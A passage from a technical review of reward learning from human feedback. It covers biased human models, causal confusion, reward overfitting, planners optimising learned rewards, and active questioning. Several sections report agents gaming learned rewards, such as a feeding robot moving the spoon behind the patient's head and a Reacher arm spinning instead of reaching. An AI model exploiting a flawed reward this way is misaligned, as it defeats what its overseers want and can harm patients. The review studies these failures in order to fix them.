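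Learning works better when researchers know what kind of mistake to look for. Reddy and others (2018), cited by Hong and colleagues, assumed that people act sensibly given their own, possibly false, beliefs about the physics of a task. They learned those beliefs explicitly, which made the inferred reward more accurate.

### Biases that reveal more

Biased behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour if the learner knows the bias. Suppose people in the corridor always take the option they value more. A patient person with a discount of 0.9 goes to the goal whenever $\theta$ is above 1.23, but an impatient person with a discount of 0.5 goes only when $\theta$ is above 4. A learner that knows about the impatience and sees the impatient person walk to the goal can therefore conclude that $\theta$ is above 4, rather than just above 1.23. If the impatient person goes to the waypoint,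 the learner can conclude only that $\theta$ is below 4, whereas the same choice by the patient person would show that it is below 1.23.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) likewise found that irrationality can help or hinder reward inference. It then compared a learner that knew the type of irrationality with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 10$. On randomly generated tasks and in a car simulation, the wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

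One gridworld has a reward at the top and another at the bottom. A myopic person who looks at most four steps ahead is aware only of the bottom reward, and goes to it. The Boltzmann learner then infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, even though the person never compared the two.

### Limited attention

More recent work replaces the Boltzmann-rational person with models from cognitive science. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model people who notice only some of the objects around them and then plan as if the others didn't exist. The probability of attending to a particular set of objects $C$ in state $s$ is

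$$P_\lambda(C \mid s) \propto \exp\big( V(s, \pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s, C) \big).$$

$V(s, \pi_C)$ is the real value of following a plan based only on the objects in $C$. The number of those objects, $|C|$, stands for mental effort, and $H_\lambda$ is a bias towards or away from certain kinds of object.

In the driving task, a car moves on a grid. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, hitting a traffic cone gives −10, and hitting a parked car gives −100 and ends the episode. On ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. In one example, the best route avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second, and one with a strong bias crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars. A standard learner that assumed full attention could infer that the strongly biased driver doesn't mind crashing.

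Banerjee and colleagues assume the reward is known and infer the biases. For each set of objects the driver might have noticed, the learner computes how likely the recorded drive would be, then averages over the sets. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, each recorded on 125 drives in 25 scenes, the learner recovered a bias about cones more accurately than one about parked cars.

The difference follows from the formula. Suppose noticing a cone saves 10 points, takes 1 unit of effort and comes with a bias of −10. The total is −1, so the driver notices the cone 27% of the time, instead of nearly always. Noticing a parked car on the route can save 200 points, the difference between gaining 100 and losing 100, so a bias of −10 has no visible effect on the driver's behaviour. An observer can therefore detect harmless biases most easily, and can't detect a bias about parked cars until it is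 strong enough to cause crashes.

All the drivers in this test followed the model that the learner assumed, so the test is circular, like other simulated tests. The larger experiments used real traffic scenes, but programs still did the driving. The model also assumes that people choose only once, at the start, what to notice.

### Limited foresight

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested their model on real people. They assume that a person looks only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number depends on the situation. Their method extends AIRL by learning one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. A separate network, the router, then learns how much weight to give each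 policy in each state by maximising the probability of the actions people took.

In one task, 52 people crossed a simulated road within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. On held-out episodes, the method's most probable action matched the person's 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for standard AIRL, and 71.8% of the time on the highway, compared with 62.9%. Measures based on the inferred planning depth also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity.

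It is less clear that the method infers better rewards. Kim, Jeong and colleagues report that the reward it learns is consistent with the one standard AIRL learns, so most of the improvement seems to come from predicting actions better under a similar reward. The router may account for part of the improvement, because it is trained directly on people's recorded actions.

A short planning depth in this model doesn't mean that a person ignores everything further ahead, as the myopic person in Chan and colleagues' grid does, because the model also uses learned estimates of later reward. If those estimates were perfect, adding up more steps explicitly would make no difference on average, and all the policies would learn the same behaviour. The policies behave differently in both tasks only because the estimates are imperfect.

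### Demonstrators who are still learning

A bias can also fade as the person gains experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer from someone who does not know at first which option is best. What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

In the weaker model, the observer knows only that the person's total loss, compared with always choosing the best option, grows more slowly than the number of choices. For a single repeated decision, the observer can guess that the person's last choice was the best one. If the person loses at most $f(T)$ over $T$ choices, an agent that follows these guesses loses at most $1 + f(T)$. With $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, the agent loses at most 101 over 10,000 choices, or about 0.01 per choice.

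But the observer can't learn how large the rewards are. Once someone in the corridor has learned that the goal is better, they may go there every time, whether $\theta$ is 2 or 20. The paper proves that for any method of inference there is a learner of this kind for whom the error in the estimated rewards never disappears.

The stronger model assumes that the person keeps making Boltzmann errors, but based on reward estimates that approach the true rewards. The observer can then count how often the person chooses each option and convert the frequencies into rewards. Suppose someone with $\theta = 2.95$ decides by coin toss on the first 20 trips and afterwards goes to the goal 80% of the time. After 100 trips, the expected frequency of going to the goal is 74%, which gives $\theta \approx 2.53$. After 1,000 trips it is 79.4%, which gives 2.90.

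The method requires $\beta$ and the sum of all the rewards as inputs, because choices reveal only differences between rewards. It also gives early and later choices equal weight. A short recording of a beginner, like those most of the human studies collected, may consist largely of early trips, which later ones must outweigh.

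## What happens when a learned reward is optimised

A learned reward can produce bad behaviour even if the human model is right and every label is correct. The labels test the reward only on the behaviour that people saw. An agent trained on the reward searches for whatever scores highest, which may be something nobody has labelled.

Suppose a robot arm is learning to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Let $x$ be the spoon's final position in centimetres, with 0 at the mouth, positive numbers in front of the face and negative numbers towards the back of the head. The true reward is $-|x|$. The spoon ends in front of the face in 98% of the labelled clips and behind the mouth in 2%, at similar distances. The learner adopts the simpler reward $-x$, which orders pairs of clips as follows.

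| Pair | Share of pairs | Ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both in front | 96.04% | All |
| One in front, one behind | 3.92% | Half |
| Both behind | 0.04% | None |

The total accuracy is 98%. But if the arm can reach from −30 to 30, an agent that maximises $-x$ moves the spoon to −30, as far from the mouth as possible. If none of the clips had shown the spoon behind the mouth, the accuracy would be 100%, and no number of similar clips would reveal the error.

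Random labelling errors matter less as answers accumulate. If the learner's model of the human is wrong, however, it misinterprets the answers, and collecting more of them can increase its confidence in the wrong reward. In the spoon example, the learner interprets every answer correctly but lacks comparisons with the spoon behind the mouth. A modest number of these would correct the learned reward.

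### Causal confusion

The spoon example simplifies a result from *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022). Causal confusion means that a learner relies on something that merely accompanies what people want. The paper covers a simulated feeding task, a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm, and Reacher, in which a simple robot arm moves its tip to a target.

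They produced good and bad trajectories by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy. They then trained the reward network on 52,326 comparisons, labelled using the true reward. In each table entry, the first number is for a policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate | True return | Learned return |
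|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% / 83% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 45.0 / 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% / 99% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 277.2 / 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% / 97% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

The last column shows that the policies trained on the learned reward earned more of it than the good policies did, so reinforcement learning had not got stuck.

In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward reducing the signed difference between spoon and mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head. In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked clips of a folded arm below clips of an arm on target, but it also rose with the speed of one joint, so spinning earned more reward than reaching the target.

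Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the actions, not on joint speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed such distractors from the network's input, performance improved drastically, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose only slightly. Across their experiments, accuracy was a poor guide to performance, and some rewards with over 99% accuracy still led to bad policies. But removing distractors requires knowing which features matter, which is part of what the learner is supposed to find out.

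Noisy labels made the confusion worse, as did hiding relevant features from the network, but neither was necessary for it.

A policy can fail in a similar way even when it is trained on the correct reward, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent trained on the true reward can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

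### Adding reasons to comparisons

A comparison shows which clip a person prefers but not why. Suppose a large red box beats a small blue one in every comparison. If we describe each clip by size and redness, the winner is $(1,1)$ and the loser is $(0,0)$. A reward for size and a reward for redness fit these answers equally well. They predict opposite preferences only when a large blue box, $(1,0)$, is compared with a small red one, $(0,1)$.

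Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger". A pretrained language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable network turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi$. Their method, ReCouPLe, splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

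$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training pushes the first part to explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to the reward of both clips. The two boxes differ in redness, so if redness belongs to the remainder, it can't contribute to the reward.

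The method was tested on four tasks in which a simulated arm has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The colours were then swapped. The table shows how often each learned reward ordered the new pairs correctly when the learner saw camera images.

| Task | One task, no reasons | Four tasks, no reasons | Four tasks with reasons |
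|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 5% | 59% | 98% |

Much of the improvement came from training on all four tasks, since neither colour identifies the right cube in every task. Adding reasons then removed most of the remaining errors. Reasons helped less consistently when the learner received the simulator's state instead of images, raising accuracy from 71% to 77% for picking but lowering it from 91% to 86% for pulling.

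Even with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on picking was 78%, compared with 54% for an ordinary learner. However, a program supplied all the reasons, and in the cube tasks they were always correct. People may give a reason that didn't determine their choice, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy or costly to obtain.

### Rewards that overfit demonstrations

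Rewards learned from demonstrations can fail in places the data doesn't cover too. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave several learners four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a square. The four paths formed an X. Maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL, learned a high reward along the X and a uniformly low one elsewhere, so an agent that starts between the arms can't tell from the reward which way to go.

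Unlike in the feeding robot's problem, the highest reward here is still close to the true goal. Agents trained on AIRL's reward from new starting positions ended at an average squared distance of 0.53 from the goal after 5 million training steps, and 0.08 after 15 million. The reward did lead agents to the goal, but they had to find it by chance.

BC-IRL changes what the reward network is trained to do:

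1. The agent acts in the simulator and updates its policy using the current reward.
2. The program measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the demonstrator's:
$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[(\pi_{\theta(\psi)}(s) - a)^2\big].$$
3. It calculates how a small change in the reward parameters $\psi$ would have changed the policy parameters $\theta$, and adjusts $\psi$ to reduce $L$.

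The reward therefore has to give useful guidance wherever the agent explores, including places the demonstrator never visited. In the point task, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose smoothly towards the centre from every direction, and the squared distance from new starting positions was 0.04. The difference from AIRL is uncertain because there were only three runs and AIRL's standard error was 0.78.

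A reaching task with a simulated Fetch arm provides better evidence. Szot and colleagues learned rewards from 100 demonstrations with goals inside a 20-centimetre cube, then used them to train new agents to reach goals in larger cubes. In a 40-centimetre cube, agents trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded in 100% of attempts and those trained on AIRL's in 94%. The original cube covers only about 5% of a 55-centimetre cube, where success fell to 76% with BC-IRL and 34% with AIRL. Behaviour cloning reached 35% there without any new training, so training on AIRL's reward no longer had an advantage over copying the demonstrations.

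BC-IRL needs a reinforcement learning algorithm whose policy update can be differentiated with respect to the reward. That excludes soft actor-critic, which many of the other methods use.

### What a low test error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study rewards that have a low error on the data but lead to a high performance loss. They call this an error-regret mismatch and attribute it mainly to the change in the agent's behaviour during training. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees a low performance loss, but that for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions that allow a mismatch.

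The two results are compatible, because the error that counts as "sufficiently low" depends on the data. Suppose a learned reward is exact except in one bad state, which it overrates by 10. The average error is 0.1 if that state makes up 1% of the data and 0.0001 if it makes up 0.001%, but an agent that finds the state does equally badly in both cases. A test error is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how rare the rarest reachable states are in the data.

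A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with such penalties.

### Planners that search against a learned reward

An agent can exploit a learned reward without any further training. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, study a planner, which chooses each action by simulating possible futures. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise it.) Their planner repeats these steps:

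1. It takes the next 20 actions of a cloned policy and creates 256 random variations.
2. It simulates each variation and adds up the learned reward.
3. It averages the variations, giving each a weight proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\lambda)$.
4. It executes the first action and plans again.

A small $\lambda$ makes the search optimise more aggressively by giving nearly all the weight to the variations with the highest scores. Bakshi and Bose planned in the true simulator, so the simulated futures were accurate. For the two running robots, they used 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons. For the Meta-World tasks of opening a drawer and sliding a plate, a program labelled some comparisons, and the two researchers labelled others without knowing the scores. The table gives the average true return.

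| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble, hard search | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
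| Search strength set from 100 ranked pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Harder search lowered the true return in all five columns when the planner used a learned reward. On the hopper, it did so even with the true reward, because planning 20 steps ahead isn't always enough to predict a fall. In a window-opening task, however, search gave better results than no search at every number of labels.

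The human drawer labels gave the worst result, although the reward learned from them predicted 97% of held-out answers. Hard search never opened the drawer in 20 attempts, while the cloned policy opened it every time. The person labelling the pairs could not rank 55 of the 300. When Bakshi and Bose ranked every pair by its true return instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 attempts. The missing rankings therefore explain only part of the failure.

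In earlier experiments, agents learned better from labellers who could declare a tie than from labellers who always chose one option. But this planner has to choose among 256 slight variations of one plan, so the order of nearly equal options matters more. Held-out accuracy is a poor measure of that order. With 500 program labels, the drawer reward had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its correlation with the true return across the planner's variations was only 0.07.

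Bakshi and Bose think the planner fails in two ways. Sometimes it reaches states whose learned reward is too high, so the learned return rises while the true return falls. At other times both returns fall, which they attribute to the optimiser's curse. Suppose 256 plans are equally good and each plan's score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring plan will seem about 2.8 better than average, but that advantage is only error and disappears when the planner scores its situation again.

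### How hard to search

They also derive a limit on the damage. Let $w_i$ be the weight of plan $i$, scaled so that the average weight is 1, and let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the reward's errors across the $N$ plans. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{predicted gain} - \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}.$$

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma_e$ is 0.5. Choosing the best of 256 plans gives a predicted gain of about 2.8, but $s$ is about 16, so the true result could be a loss of 5.2. Averaging the best 64 plans equally gives a predicted gain of about 1.27 with $s \approx 1.73$, which guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.4. This guarantee applies to the average return of the selected plans, but the robot executes a blend of them and then plans again.

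Using this bound requires an estimate of $\sigma_e$. Bakshi and Bose get one by having someone rank 100 pairs of the planner's own variations and checking how often the learned reward ranks them the same way. If the rankings match no more than half the time, the planner stops searching. They call this the safest remedy they tested, and the drawer and plate tasks succeeded in every run. But the cloned policy without planning did better in four of the five columns. With the human drawer labels, the method always turned the search off.

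Most of these rankings came from a program that used the true return. When the person who had labelled the drawer clips also ranked the 100 pairs, the robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 attempts, compared with all 10 when the other researcher ranked them. People can't detect errors in the learned reward if they make the same errors themselves. Both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, which made the reward look more accurate on the rest. Correcting for this raised the robot's success with the first person's rankings to 10 out of 10.

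The cautious ensemble averages the outputs of five reward networks and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. It helped on the drawer task when the labels came from a program but not when they came from humans, possibly because the networks had all learned the same mistakes.

The most effective remedy was to label episodes produced by the planner. Bakshi and Bose split 500 labels equally between these episodes and the original drawer data. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504, and 975 with the cautious ensemble. That is about as good as 2,000 labels on the original data, and better than the cloned policy.

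### Asking people about what is missing

A robot can also look for gaps in its data before it acts. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The model gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

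$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along trajectory $\tau$. A person who doesn't care has $\theta_i = 0$, while one who isn't paying attention has $\beta_i = 0$. Both remove the feature from the formula, so demonstrations can't distinguish them.

The robot therefore looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It names such a feature, asks for demonstrations that take it into account, and gives the new demonstrations more weight when estimating that feature's importance.

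Twelve people tried this with a real Franka arm. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while asking for demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018. Showing people the robot's current behaviour first didn't help either. Much of the difference came from the new weighting. Without it, naming the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three groups got the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore have helped mainly by giving the learner information about what people were attending to.

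In a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps its estimates for features that people demonstrated well, discards its estimates for those they neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the comparisons with the highest information gain, which usually involve the neglected features. In simulation, after five questions, this improved the reward by an average of 13% compared with the usual starting estimate.

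Twelve people answered ten questions per task. Both the new starting estimate and naming the neglected feature significantly improved the learned reward, and naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. However, focusing on one feature doesn't show how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, rewards learned with explanations improved at first, then got worse as the questions continued.

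In both human studies, the researchers told the system which feature was missing, so the studies didn't test whether the system could identify it. The method also needs a list of candidate features, and can generate queries about the laptop only if distance to the laptop is on that list. It doesn't search for unfamiliar states in which the learned reward might be wrong.

### Asking throughout training

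Continuing to question people while the policy trains deals with these failures more directly, because the agent's own behaviour shows where the reward needs testing. If the feeding robot starts moving the spoon behind the patient's head, the next comparisons will include that movement and people will reject it. Continued updates similarly kept Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents from exploiting their reward networks for long. Tien and colleagues collected all their labels before training the policy, so their results show the risk of labelling only once. They recommend interactive questioning as a way to separate causes from distractors.

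Answering 250 comparisons takes only 13 to 21 minutes at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported. But someone has to be available whenever the agent's behaviour changes, and a new environment may require more comparisons. Demonstrations take longer, at about 16 seconds each in the first Franka study, and are more tiring. On a 100-point scale, people rated the physical demand at 32 for guiding the arm and 4 for answering comparisons, although the two studies had different participants.

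People also have to see bad behaviour to reject it, which is a problem on a real robot. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found that three leading reward models for robots overrate unsafe or careless behaviour, and they blame training data that consist mainly of successes. Even a modest amount of data on real bad behaviour improved the models' agreement with people. Merker and colleagues showed their comparisons in simulation because arbitrary movements would have been unsafe on the real arm and a safety filter would have hidden the behaviour people needed to judge.

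It isn't clear how well people can provide the labels that helped the drawer planner most. Those labels came from a program, which can rank two clips however similar they are.
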